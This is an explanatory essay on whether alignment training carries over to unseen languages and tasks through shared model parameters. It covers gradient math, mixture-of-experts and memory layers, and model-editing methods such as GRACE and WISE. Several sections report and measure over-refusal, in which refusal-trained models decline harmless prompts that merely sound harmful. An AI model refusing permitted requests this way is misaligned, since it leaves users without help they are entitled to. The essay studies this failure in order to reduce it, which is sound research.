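# Does alignment training need shared parameters in order to generalize?

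## What the question means

Alignment training is meant to make a language model refuse harmful requests, tell the truth and act as its developers intend. It comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. Alignment training can cover only some of the situations a model will meet, so developers rely on its effects carrying over to the rest. One explanation for why they carry over is that different inputs run through the same parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, so changing them for one input also changes how the model handles another. If so, it matters how a model divides its parameters among inputs, and many current models divide them a great deal.

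Suppose a developer uses only English chats to train a model to refuse help with violent crime. After release, one user makes the same kind of request in Swahili. Another gives the model a web browser and an email account and has it work as an agent on a long task with one harmful step. If the model refuses in either case, something inside it must have connected the new input to what it learned from the English chats.

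Such gaps are common. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) audited 20 datasets with material in Hausa, Swahili or French and found no native-language coverage of self-harm or sexual content in Hausa or Swahili. Anthropic has written that when it trained Claude 4, the vast majority of its alignment data was standard chat without agentic tool use. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes an open model with public training data. For the model's reasoning version, the first stage after pretraining used 2.27 million prompts, including about 90,000 safety prompts and, in a separate category, about 99,000 multilingual prompts.

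### How training changes a model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that transform them. The vector at a given layer is the model's representation of the input at that point. The model then produces a probability for every possible next token. The model's parameters determine all of these transformations.

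Training changes the parameters through gradient steps. The software runs an example through the model and computes a loss, a number that measures how far the output is from the desired one. It then computes each parameter's gradient, which is how the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly, and shifts the parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. A parameter that played no part in processing the example has a gradient of zero, so the example's gradient does not move it. Some training software can still change such a parameter. Weight decay, for instance, shrinks parameters at every step whether or not the example used them. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) switched to plain gradient descent after noticing that such features interact unexpectedly with updates to a few parameters.

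Developers use gradient steps in several kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning, they supply pairs of prompts and good responses, and each step raises the probability of the tokens in the good response. In the example, the prompt would be a harmful request in English and the response would be a refusal. Preference training uses a better and a worse response to the same prompt, and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. The score can come from a model of human judgements or from a fixed rule that checks the answer. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes training with a fixed rule as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

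Olmo 3 went through supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, in that order. Safety prompts have their own category in the first two stages but not in reinforcement learning, which draws on mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat.

Training on given data, by any method, changes some of the model's parameters, which are called the updated set. An input's active set is the parameters that affect the model's output on that input. The overlap is the parameters in both sets. In the Swahili example, the overlap is the parameters that training on English refusals changed and that also affect the model's output on the Swahili request. Transfer means improvement on inputs that the training left out, and interference means damage to behaviour on other inputs.

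### What inputs share in different designs

The simplest case is a dense model, in which every token passes through all the parameters of every layer. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) contrasts newer designs with dense models, which apply the same parameters to all inputs. English chat, Swahili chat and an agent's tool calls go through the same matrices. The exception is the table that converts tokens into vectors, where each token in the vocabulary has its own row and reads only that row.

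A mixture-of-experts model splits part of each layer into many subnetworks, called experts. A small component called the router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores, and the layer combines their outputs, usually as a weighted sum (Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*). Many models add shared experts, which run on every token regardless of the router (*Rethinking Routing Exploration in Modern Mixture-of-Experts*, 2026). All inputs also use the same router and the same attention mechanism, which moves information between tokens.

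Shared parameters can be a small fraction of a model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token. Each of its expert layers has one shared expert and 384 routed ones, and each token uses six of the routed ones. *Multi-GPU MoE Inference with Adaptive Expert Offloading* (2026) reports that routed experts make up more than 90% of the weights in three recent open models.

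That figure makes the inputs look more separate than they are. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) gives exact parameter counts for a 31.75-billion-parameter model for Indian languages, and we can calculate the amount of sharing from them. Routed experts hold 29.4 billion parameters, of which each token uses about 1.4 billion. Every token also uses the same 1.9 billion parameters in the shared experts, attention, routers, output layer and a few smaller parts. So two tokens that go to entirely different routed experts still share about 58% of their active parameters.

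A request also contains many tokens. If the router in a DeepSeek-V4-Pro layer picked six of 384 experts at random for each token, a request of 100 tokens would use about 79% of them. Real routers pick some experts more often than others, so the true share is probably lower. Two long inputs would still usually share at least one routed expert, though how often they use the same ones varies.

Memory layers divide parameters much more finely. *Memory Layers at Scale* (Berges, Oğuz and colleagues, 2024) defines them as a trainable lookup that adds parameters to a model without adding computation. The layer turns a token's representation into a query, compares it with the keys of a large set of slots, and returns a weighted mix of the values in the best-matching slots. Lin and colleagues replaced one ordinary layer of about 50 million parameters with a table of a million slots, from which each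 token uses 32,768 numbers. All the slots are trainable, but each training input updates only a handful, as *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019) points out. All tokens share the parts that form the query and process the result.

A model can choose a slot without using the meaning of the text. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026), from DeepSeek and Peking University, introduces Engram, a lookup table in which a fixed formula uses the last few tokens of text to pick entries. A Swahili phrase and its English translation would normally fetch different entries, however similar the model's representations of them. DeepSeek-V4 uses a related rule in its first three expert layers, where the identity of the token alone decides which experts it goes to. Ordinary routers and memory layers choose based on the representation, so two inputs that the model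 encodes alike can go to the same experts or memory slots.

An adapter adds a small set of trainable parameters to a model and leaves the original parameters fixed. The most common kind adds the product of two thin matrices, A and B, to a weight matrix W, so the layer applies W + AB. Every input that passes through W also passes through AB, unless a developer has set the adapter to switch on only for chosen requests.

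### Small updates and input-specific updates

The number of parameters in an update does not determine how many inputs use it. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) attached an adapter with 13 trainable numbers, 26 bytes in all, to a model of 7.6 billion parameters. Each number scales a fixed pattern of changes to the model's weight matrices, so the model uses all 13 for every input. A single routed expert in the Indian-language model is about 770,000 times larger than this adapter, but the model does not use it for tokens that the router sends elsewhere.

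| Component | Trainable parameters | Which tokens use it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter on the 7.6-billion-parameter model | 13 | All | Morris and colleagues |
| Shared expert, one layer | 19,955,712 | All | *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* |
| Routed expert, one layer | 9,977,856 | Those the router sends to it | *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* |
| Value in one memory slot | 1,024 | Those whose query matches the slot's key | Lin and colleagues |
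| Row of the input table | 2,688 | One entry in the vocabulary | *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* |

If a researcher trains a tiny adapter on English refusals and the model then also refuses in Swahili, the result is not evidence against a need for shared parameters, because both languages use the adapter. To test whether sharing is needed, an experiment has to limit which inputs use the changed parameters, not just count those parameters.

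### The two claims

People often conflate two claims about shared parameters. The first is that sharing is necessary, meaning that training on some inputs improves behaviour on an unseen input only if that input uses parameters the training changed. The second is that sharing is sufficient, meaning that training improves behaviour on any unseen input that uses some of those parameters.

Taken strictly, the claim that generalization needs shared parameters is close to a truism. If training changes nothing that affects the model's output on the Swahili request, the model will answer that request exactly as it did before. A model with wholly different parameters can learn the same behavior by training on the first model's outputs, which is how DeepSeek combined a set of specialist models into one, but then the second model has been trained too. The claim becomes worth testing when it specifies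 whether transfer needs broad overlap or only a little, and whether it matters if the overlap is in the experts or in the parameters that every token uses.

To test whether shared parameters are necessary in this fuller sense, researchers could confine an update to parameters that unseen inputs seldom use. The model would still have to learn the training cases, because otherwise a lack of transfer would show only that the training had failed. If transfer then weakened as unseen inputs used fewer of the updated parameters, that would support the claim. Full transfer when unseen inputs used very few of them would count against it.

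A dense model is the natural test of whether shared parameters are sufficient for alignment training to generalize, because different inputs share nearly all of its parameters. If such a model is trained in English and then refuses a request in English but helps with the same request in Swahili, that one clear failure refutes the claim that shared parameters are always enough. Supporting the weaker claim that more sharing makes generalization more likely would require a trend across many inputs, with other factors held equal.

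Other things are seldom equal, mainly because the model represents inputs differently. Two inputs can pass through the same matrices as very different vectors, so a change to those matrices may strongly affect an English request but barely affect a Swahili one. In mixture-of-experts models, it is even harder to tell whether transfer comes from shared parameters or similar representations, since routers usually pick experts by representation. Inputs that the model encodes alike will tend to share experts too, so either explanation could account for a correlation between shared experts and good transfer. Separating them requires an intervention, such as forcing tokens through different experts or restricting what training may change.

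Sharing parameters does not always help. Lin and colleagues start from the intuition that training on new material damages old abilities because all tasks share the trainable parameters. Bandarkar and colleagues argue that abilities generalize across languages because the languages share experts. Both views can be true, since a change to shared parameters made for one input can help or hurt another, depending on how the two inputs' gradients line up.

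### How researchers measure transfer

Transfer can be shown only by a held-out test, which here means a test on a language, task, format or domain that was absent from the training data. This is stricter than the usual machine learning practice of setting aside some examples of the same kind. Even the usual practice takes work. Ettinger and colleagues tuned Olmo 3's ability to handle long documents on one set of tests and kept another unseen, but they acknowledge that the two partly overlap. They also removed post-training examples that shared at least half of a test item's eight-token sequences. Such a filter would miss a Swahili translation of an English example, so a claim of transfer across languages requires knowing which languages were in the training data. It also requires testing the model before the training, because the model may already have refused some of the test requests.

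The usual measure of refusal is the harmful-response rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully. Some papers, including *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026), report it as attack success rate. Lower is better, but a low rate can be misleading, because a model with poor Swahili may reply with harmless nonsense, and a model that has become overcautious may refuse every request, harmless or not.

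Refusing harmless requests is called over-refusal, and a test of refusal has to include harmless requests to detect it. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reports the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests and subtracts the second from the first. A model that refuses 90% of harmful requests and 30% of harmless ones scores 60 points. A model that refuses everything scores zero, even though it gives no harmful responses.

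## Theory: when learning from one input changes another

Whether training on an English request changes a model's answer to a Swahili one depends on the gradients for the two requests. Elementary calculus shows how these gradients combine, which settles the strict form of the claim that generalization requires shared parameters. It also shows how two inputs can share every parameter and still barely affect each other.

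### The effect of one gradient step

Let θ be all the model's parameters and Lᵢ the loss on training example i, here an English request paired with a refusal. The gradient of Lᵢ, written gᵢ, has one entry per parameter. A plain gradient step replaces θ with θ − ηgᵢ, where the step size η is a small positive number.

Example j is a Swahili request that the training left out, with its own loss Lⱼ and gradient gⱼ. To estimate how Lⱼ responds to a small change in the parameters, multiply each parameter's change by its entry in gⱼ and add up the results. The step on example i changed the parameters by −ηgᵢ, so

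change in Lⱼ ≈ −η (gᵢ · gⱼ)

The dot product gᵢ · gⱼ multiplies the two gradients parameter by parameter and sums the products. Training on the English request lowers the loss on the Swahili one if the dot product is positive and raises it if the dot product is negative. *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (Riemer, Cases and colleagues, 2018) defines the first case as transfer and the second as interference. The dot product is the same in either order, so a small step on the Swahili request would help or hurt the English one equally.

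The formula is a first-order approximation. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) proves that the error for one step of language-model training is on the order of η², which is negligible when the step is small. Over a long training run, the gradients change, so the dot product differs from step to step, and the total effect is the sum of the effects of all the steps.

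A parameter contributes to the sum only if its gradient is nonzero on both examples. If the updated set and the active set of j share no parameters, every product is zero. The approximation then agrees with the exact rule that training cannot change the output on j without some overlap, however large or numerous the steps. This holds only if the active set includes the router, because a change to the router can activate other experts.

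A dot product of zero is weaker evidence than disjoint parameter sets, because two examples can share millions of parameters whose gradient products cancel. In that case, a larger step or a few more steps may still change the output. The formula also sets no minimum overlap. One shared parameter with a large gradient on both examples can outweigh a million with tiny gradients, which is why an adapter of 13 numbers can change a model's behaviour on every input.

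Riemer and colleagues point out that the more parameters examples share, the greater the potential for both transfer and interference between them. They call this the transfer-interference trade-off. Methods that protect old abilities by having examples share fewer parameters also give up some of the benefit that learning from one example could bring to another.

Their own method tries to improve the trade-off by training the model to have better-aligned gradients. Ideally, the usual loss would include a reward for positive dot products between the gradients of randomly chosen examples, but that requires second derivatives, which take a lot of computation. The method approximates this by keeping a small memory of earlier examples, training on several of them in sequence together with the new one, and then moving the parameters only part of the way towards where the sequence ended. It consistently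 beat the methods they compared it with on learning a stream of changing tasks, and its lead grew as the tasks changed more. So the effect of one example on another depends partly on earlier training, not only on the architecture.

### A worked example of refusal

Suppose a model's tendency to refuse is a single score, w · φ(x), where φ(x) lists how strongly the model detects certain features in request x, and w holds one trainable weight per feature. All the weights start at zero, so every request scores 0. The training target is a score of 1 on a harmful English request, with the loss (score − 1)²/2 and a step size of 0.5.

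The gradient of this loss is (score − 1) times φ(x). At the start it is −1 for the features "harmful" and "English", and 0 for "Swahili". One step therefore raises the weights on "harmful" and "English" to 0.5 each and leaves the weight on "Swahili" at zero. These weights determine the scores of other requests.

| Request | "harmful" | "English" | "Swahili" | Score after one English step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
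| Harmful, English (the training example) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Harmful, Swahili | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Harmful, Swahili, weakly detected | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Harmless security question, Swahili | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Harmless security question, English | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Recipe, English | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The harmful Swahili request gets half the effect through the one feature it shares with the training example. The dot product of the two gradients is 1, so the formula predicts that the Swahili loss will fall by 0.5. It actually falls by 0.375, from 0.5 to 0.125, because a step size of 0.5 is too large for the approximation to be accurate.

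Overlap alone is not enough for training to generalize. In the third row, the overlap is the weight on "harmful", as in the second, but the score barely moves. Researchers have found weak refusal signals in low-resource languages, and a model with such a signal would gain little in those languages from English training, however many parameters the languages shared.

Sharing parameters can also cause over-refusal. The security questions look somewhat harmful, so they pick up part of the refusal score, and the model refuses them if the score climbs high enough. A single training example does not determine which of its two features was the reason to refuse, so even the recipe scores 0.5 just for being in English.

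If the developer adds the recipe to the training data with a target of 0 and keeps training until both English examples are right, the weight on "English" returns to 0 and the weight on "harmful" rises to 1. The harmful Swahili request then scores 1.0 instead of 0.5, although the new data contained no Swahili. The harmless security question scores 0.4 in both languages, which is better than before in English but worse in Swahili.

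If a table with a separate entry for each request replaces the feature weights, each request uses only one weight. The English request used two before, so a single step must now have size 1 to reach the target. After that step, the English request scores 1.0 and the Swahili request stays at 0, because the step doesn't update the weight that the Swahili request uses. The recipe and the security questions also stay at 0, so the table causes no over-refusal.

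Finally, we can put a fixed encoder in front of the table. The encoder is a shared part of the model that turns each request into a representation, which determines the entry the request reads. If pretraining has taught the encoder to represent a request and its translation alike, both read the same entry, and training that changes only that entry's number gives both a score of 1.0. A very local update can therefore transfer fully if a shared component already treats the inputs as the same. If the encoder mistakenly sends the security question to that entry too, the question also scores 1.0. Experiments on memory layers have tested how well such local updates transfer in real models.

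### Why overlap is not enough in larger models

In a neural network the features are not labelled "harmful" or "Swahili", but similar arithmetic applies. Consider one layer that multiplies a vector of activations h by a matrix W. For a single token, the gradient for W is the product of two vectors: h itself, and a vector δ that records how the loss depends on the layer's output. The dot product between two examples' gradients for that matrix then works out as

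(δᵢ · δⱼ) × (hᵢ · hⱼ)

Both examples use all of W, but the result is zero if their activations are at right angles. It is negative if the activations are similar and reducing the two losses requires opposite changes in the output. Sharing the matrix makes an effect possible, and the two similarities determine its size and direction.

For whole models, Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, similarly splits the effect of a training step into three parts. The first measures how the training example pushes the outputs to change. The second, the similarity term, measures how strongly a change made for one input moves the outputs on another. The third converts the raw outputs into probabilities. The similarity term can be large while the first part points in a harmful direction, as happens when a harmless question closely resembles a dangerous one.

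Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this similarity during refusal training in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*. They trained three dense models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. The two larger models learned to answer more than 90% of harmful test prompts safely, but all three also refused more than 20% of prompts that only sounded harmful, such as "How to kill a python process". Throughout training, the gradients of 25 harmful prompts stayed highly similar to those of 25 harmful-sounding ones. Even ordinary prompts briefly reached a refusal probability of about 10%, much like the recipe in the worked example.

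They then added a stage before refusal training that pushed the representations of the two kinds of prompt apart at a middle layer. This reduced the gradient similarity, and the same refusal training then caused fewer refusals of harmless prompts. On OR-Bench, a set of 1,319 harmless prompts that sound harmful, Qwen2.5-7B answered 71%, compared with 34% without the added stage, while its rate of safe responses to harmful prompts fell from 95% to 94%. Llama-3-8B went from 59% to 85% on OR-Bench and from 93% to 91% on safety. The Llama model also lost several points on some knowledge tests, and a judge model preferred the larger models' answers less often than before.

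The experiment is useful here because refusal spread to harmless prompts much less once the model represented them differently, even though the architecture did not change. Its similarity measure gives only the strength of the coupling between two prompts, not its sign, so distinguishing transfer from interference also requires knowing what response each prompt needs.

### How similar inputs and similar answers interact

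Hiratani (2024), in *Disentangling and Mitigating the Impact of Task Similarity for Continual Learning*, solved a case in which input similarity and answer similarity vary separately. A linear network learns one task and then faces another. The number ρₐ is the correlation between the two tasks' input features, from 0 to 1, and ρ_b is the correlation between the outputs they require. Learning the first task improves performance on the second by

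ρₐ(2ρ_b − ρₐ)

Transfer is 1, its maximum, when the tasks are identical, and 0 when the inputs are unrelated. If the inputs are fully alike but the required outputs correlate at only 0.25, transfer is −0.5, meaning the network would have done better on the second task without learning the first. Raising the input similarity ρₐ increases transfer only until it equals the output similarity ρ_b. Beyond that, the network responds strongly to the familiar features and increasingly gives the wrong answer.

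Hiratani then switched on only a random fraction α of the inputs for each task, a crude version of sending tasks through different parts of a network. This replaces ρₐ in the formula with αρₐ. With a tenth of the inputs active, transfer between identical tasks falls from 1 to 0.19. With a quarter active, transfer in the harmful case above rises from −0.5 to about +0.06. Separating tasks therefore reduces helpful transfer when they need the same responses and limits harm when they don't, so a designer who doesn't know which case will arise has to compromise. Averaged over all combinations of similarity, transfer in this model was highest with three quarters of the inputs active.

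Hiratani let both tasks use all the inputs but allowed training to change only the weights leading from some of them. The size of that subset made no difference to transfer. This result depends on the inputs being highly redundant, so that any reasonable subset carries the information the network needs. It still shows that restricting which weights training may change can affect transfer differently from restricting which weights an input may use.

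*An Analytic Theory of Generalization Dynamics and Transfer Learning* (Lampinen and Ganguli, 2018) found that when a linear network learns two tasks at once, the benefit depends on how well the relevant input features align and how strong each task's signal is against the noise, but not on the responses the tasks require. A task too noisy to learn alone became learnable beside a well-aligned task with a strong signal. The required responses did not matter because the network has a separate group of output units for each task, so conflicting responses cannot interfere with each other. This explains the apparent disagreement with Hiratani about the role of the outputs. A chat model refuses and complies with the same vocabulary, so Hiratani's set-up is the closer analogy for over-refusal.

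Partial similarity between tasks can also cause forgetting. In *Maslow's Hammer for Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lee, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues (2022) studied a small network with two hidden units, enough to give each of two tasks its own. When the second task was unrelated to the first, the network mostly used the spare unit for it and retained the first task. When the tasks were nearly identical, it reused the old unit with little forgetting. Forgetting was worst at intermediate similarity, where training partly adapted the old unit to the second task and so damaged performance on the first. Gradient descent did not always find separate solutions, even though the network had room for them.

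### Sharing a layer does not guarantee a shared representation

The formula for one step treats the gradients as fixed, but over many steps, training can make the network's internal representations of two inputs more similar.

*The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) studied how learning from one input affects another in networks that send different inputs along different paths. Each input comes from one of several input domains, and the network must answer in one of several output domains. Each input domain has its own first layer and each output domain has its own last layer, but all routes share a middle layer. With seven domains on each side, there are 49 routes. The researchers trained each input domain with only four of the output domains, and the network then worked perfectly on the routes it had not been trained on.

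An untrained route succeeds because other routes have trained all its parts. Its first layer has learned to translate the input domain into a common representation, and its last layer to translate that representation into the output domain. A network with a dedicated path for every route could also learn all the training cases, but its untrained routes would run through untrained weights.

The shared middle layer led to reliable generalization only once training covered about 40% of the routes. Parts of a network that serve many routes receive gradients from all of them and so learn faster, which favours a common solution. When training covered few routes, this advantage was too small, and the network did badly on the untrained ones. In tests on altered images of digits, with 10,000 possible routes, the network did nearly as well on untrained routes as on trained ones once training covered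 a similar share.

The size of the initial weights also mattered. The network developed the common representation when its initial weights were small. With large ones, it learned the trained routes equally well but kept a separate random representation for each domain and failed on the untrained routes. The architecture and the shared layer were the same in both cases, so sharing was not sufficient for generalization, though these networks are far simpler than a language model.

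Alignment training starts from a pretrained model, whose representations already relate many inputs. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* cites earlier experiments in which the relative influence of one input on others stayed roughly stable during language model fine-tuning, and Lu and colleagues saw the same stability during refusal training. If that holds generally, pretraining largely determines where refusal will spread, and ordinary refusal training mostly uses existing connections between inputs.

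### Learners that need examples everywhere

The separate-entry table is an extreme case of a local learner, whose answer on an input depends mainly on nearby training examples. In *The Curse of Highly Variable Functions for Local Kernel Machines*, Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux studied how many examples such learners need. The methods they studied predict by adding up contributions from the training examples, each weighted by its similarity to the new input. In the main case, similarity falls off quickly with distance, following a Gaussian curve.

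Each training example then contributes one bump to the learned function. A sum of k bumps of equal width can cross zero at most 2k times along a straight line. So if the correct answer switches between yes and no 2k times along some line, the learner needs at least k examples, even if a short rule could describe the pattern of switches.

Their strongest example is parity, or whether a string of bits contains an even number of ones. Changing any single bit changes the answer, so a string's nearest neighbours always have the opposite answer. A learner that uses bumps centred on the strings needs at least 2^(d−1) of them for strings of d bits, or 524,288 for 20 bits, although a program of a few lines can compute parity for strings of any length.

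Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, make the argument in terms of parameters. Under local generalization, each region of the input space in effect has its own parameters, so the learner learns nothing about other regions from an example in one. In a distributed representation, many features describe each input, and inputs that are far apart share features. Because the features combine, the number of regions they can distinguish can grow exponentially with the number of features.

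Suppose that the requests a model should refuse vary by 20 languages, 15 kinds of harm and 10 formats. A purely local learner needs examples of all 3,000 combinations, while a learner that adds up separate contributions from language, harm and format has only 45 weights to set. In *Additive Gaussian Processes*, Duvenaud, Nickisch and Rasmussen (2011) built an additive predictor, in which training on one point can change the prediction at a distant point if the two share even one input value. They trained it on points from an L-shaped region of a surface made by adding two waves, and it correctly predicted a peak far outside that region.

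Adding up the separate contributions of each input works only if the inputs don't interact. Duvenaud and colleagues used a method that estimates from the data how much inputs interact. It attributed 78% of the variation in a heart-disease dataset to single inputs acting alone, but almost all the variation in a robot-arm dataset to eight inputs acting together. Refusal also involves interactions. The effect of "kill" depends on whether its object is a person or a computer process, so a system that scored each word separately would get one of the two wrong.

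The argument against local learners also depends on how they measure distance. Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux acknowledge that if the data lie on a low-dimensional surface within a much larger space, only the surface's dimensions matter. Bengio, Courville and Vincent add that local methods can still work well on top of a learned representation, because learning the representation amounts to learning what counts as near. A Swahili request and its English translation share few words but may be close together in a language model's middle layers, so a local method applied to those layers could treat them as the same case.

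The theory predicts poor transfer where related inputs reach different parameters. Whether they do depends on how well the shared parts of the model detect the relation, so the theory does not imply that a sparse or modular model must generalize badly.

### Ways around disjointness

If an unseen input uses none of the updated parameters, the model's behaviour on that input can still improve, but only because of something other than the original weight update.

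A developer can train each module separately. If Swahili requests use their own experts, the developer can train those experts directly on Swahili refusals. This approach doesn't rely on transfer, so, like a local learner, it needs training data for every kind of input it has to cover. Machine translation can supply much of that data, in which case the translation system is what relates English requests to Swahili ones.

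Routing an input to a different component can have the same effect as changing the component it already uses. In the table example, redirecting the Swahili request to the English entry would raise its score from 0 to 1.0 without altering any entry. *Theory on Mixture-of-Experts in Continual Learning* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2024) analyses a simplified model in which each new task trains only the expert that receives it, but changes the router's parameters for all the experts. Because the tasks share the router, training on one task can move another to a different expert. Under the paper's training rules, similar tasks come to share an expert, but the system settles only if the developer eventually stops updating the router.

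The choice of active inputs can also depend on a trial. Hiratani tested the first task's active inputs on the second task, and the lower the error, the more likely the network was to keep them. Compared with choosing new inputs at random, this improved transfer on average and only slightly reduced retention of the first task.

Written instructions can change a model's responses without updating its weights. A developer can place a rule such as "refuse to help with violent crime in any language" before every conversation. The attention mechanism, which all inputs use, then lets the rule influence the response to the Swahili request. The rule works only as well as the model follows instructions in Swahili, which it learned to do through earlier training of its shared parameters.

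An outside filter uses a separate classifier to block harmful requests or answers without changing the model. It can protect every expert and every route, but a filter trained only on English still has to generalize to Swahili. Filters also sometimes misjudge what is harmful. Lu and colleagues tested a related method, SCANS, in which an external classifier determines how to adjust the model's internal refusal signal. With SCANS, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 87% of harmless OR-Bench prompts, up from 72%, but it handled 65% of harmful prompts safely, down from 72%.

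## Experiments with updates confined to memory slots or chosen regions

In theory, an update to a small part of a model can transfer fully if a shared part routes related inputs to the part that training changed. Researchers have tested how well this works in language models, mostly while trying to correct or add facts without damaging other abilities. Some methods keep each correction in a small store that the model uses only for certain inputs. Gradient routing controls which part of the model a training example can change, but the model can use the changed part for any input.

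### Corrections that apply within a radius

Model editing changes a trained model's answers to particular questions without retraining the whole model. *Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method, GRACE, for correcting a deployed model's errors one at a time. GRACE leaves the original weights alone and adds a table at one layer. Each entry's key is the model's representation of a question it got wrong. Its value is a trained vector that makes the model give the right answer, and its radius sets how close another question's representation must be to the key for that vector to be used.

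The lookup has four steps:

1. The layers below the table process a question as usual and produce its representation.
2. The software measures the distance from that representation to every key and finds the nearest one.
3. If the distance is smaller than that key's radius, the stored value replaces the layer's normal output. In models that write text token by token, this happens only at the last token of the prompt.
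4. If the distance is larger, the layer runs as if the table did not exist.

How GRACE stores a correction depends on the nearby keys. If the question is far from every key, GRACE adds an entry with a preset starting radius and trains its value with 100 steps of gradient descent. If the question is close to a key with the same answer, GRACE expands that key's radius to include it. If the question is close to a key with a different answer, GRACE adds a separate entry and sets both radii to half the distance between the two keys.

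In a small T5 model, the value in each memory entry is 512 numbers. An unseen question uses either all of them or none, so researchers can check question by question whether a correction transfers only to questions that use the corrected entry.

Hartvigsen and colleagues corrected this model, which has 60 million parameters, on 200 factual questions in five phrasings each. They scored answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1. After 1,000 corrections, the score on the corrected questions rose from 0.31 to 0.96, while the score on the model's original test questions fell from 0.72 to 0.69. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer resulted in scores of 0.82 on the corrected questions and 0.56 on the original ones.

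GRACE needed only 137 keys because one key often covered several phrasings of a question. For example, five phrasings of a question about which war Carlos W. Colby fought in shared one key. But the model had been corrected on all these phrasings, so the score of 0.96 does not measure transfer. To measure transfer, the researchers took ten phrasings of each of 1,000 questions, corrected the model on a random half and tested it on the rest. The score on the unseen half rose steadily as the model received more corrections.

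How well the corrections transferred depended on the layer and the starting radius. They transferred best in middle layers, probably because the model represents differently worded questions most alike there. In a late layer with a small starting radius, they did not transfer at all. A larger starting radius covered more rephrasings but also more unrelated questions.

With a starting radius of 0.1 in a middle layer, 60% of the unseen phrasings eventually fell inside some key's radius, and the model answered most of those correctly. So when a correction failed to transfer, it was usually because the new phrasing fell outside every key's radius.

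A question can retrieve a stored correction and still get the wrong answer. In an example from Hartvigsen and colleagues, changing a model's answer about the latest pandemic in the US from swine flu to COVID leaves its answer about the second-to-last pandemic unchanged. A wider radius would not solve this, because each stored value produces one answer, so the second question would also get "COVID".

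### Why transfer collapsed in larger models

GRACE did much worse on paraphrases when *WISE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested it on LLaMA-2 and Mistral, two models of about 7 billion parameters. After 1,000 corrections, LLaMA-2 still gave the desired answer to 93% of the corrected questions, and its answers to unrelated questions had not changed. But it gave the desired answer to only 8% of paraphrases, down from 36% after a single correction. Mistral's rate on paraphrases fell from 36% to 2%.

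Wang and colleagues traced the poor transfer partly to the keys' shrinking radii. If the starting radius is 3 and a question with a different answer lands 2 units from an existing key, both radii become 1. If a third question with yet another answer then lands 0.4 units from the first key, that key's radius drops to 0.2, and it no longer covers a paraphrase 0.5 units away. In their tests, the radii shrank exponentially as corrections accumulated. Starting radii of 1, 3, 10 and 500 all led to poor transfer and almost no interference.

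Shrinking radii cannot fully explain the poor transfer, because it was already poor after one correction. The unedited LLaMA-2 scored 36% on the dataset, so the first correction may not have helped with paraphrases at all. Wang and colleagues suspect that the keys cause the problem. T5 has an encoder that processes the whole question, whereas LLaMA-2 and Mistral are built to predict the next token, and the representation of a prompt's last token may not capture the prompt's meaning well.

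A question that misses every key gets the model's original answer, so missed lookups do not explain a fall below 36% either. If the scores are comparable, some paraphrases must have matched the wrong key.

WISE copies one weight matrix in a mid-to-late layer and trains only the copy. For each input, the software measures how much the layer's output differs between the copy and the original. If the difference is above a threshold, the model uses the copy, and otherwise it uses the original. An extra loss term trains the copy to produce large differences on corrected questions and small ones on unrelated text. WISE also divides the corrections into groups, trains a random fifth of the copy's weights on each group, and merges the results.

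The table gives the scores for LLaMA-2 after 1,000 corrections. The last column is the share of unrelated questions whose answers stayed the same.

| Method | Corrected questions | Paraphrases | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with a penalty on changing important parameters | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| GRACE | 0.93 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| WISE without the extra loss term | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
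| WISE | 0.77 | 0.72 | 1.00 |

Fine-tuning and WISE transferred corrections to paraphrases about equally well, but fine-tuning also changed nearly all the answers to unrelated questions. Corrections could therefore transfer to paraphrases without unrelated questions also using the changed parameters. However, adding the extra loss term lowered WISE's paraphrase score from 0.79 to 0.72.

The gap between GRACE and WISE is harder to interpret, because the methods differ in several ways. Each entry GRACE adds to LLaMA-2 is a vector of 4,096 numbers trained for one answer. WISE trains about 9 million numbers for each group of corrections, and every question that reaches the copy uses the merged result. WISE's corrections therefore share parameters with one another, even though those parameters are separate from the rest of the model.

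Some of that sharing seems to help. Wang and colleagues gave the groups of corrections either entirely separate or partly overlapping parts of the matrix. With five groups, overlap raised the paraphrase score from 0.61 to 0.68. It raised the score in three of the four settings they tried and lowered it slightly in the other. The researchers think the overlapping parts act as anchors when the groups are merged, so the benefit may be specific to merging.

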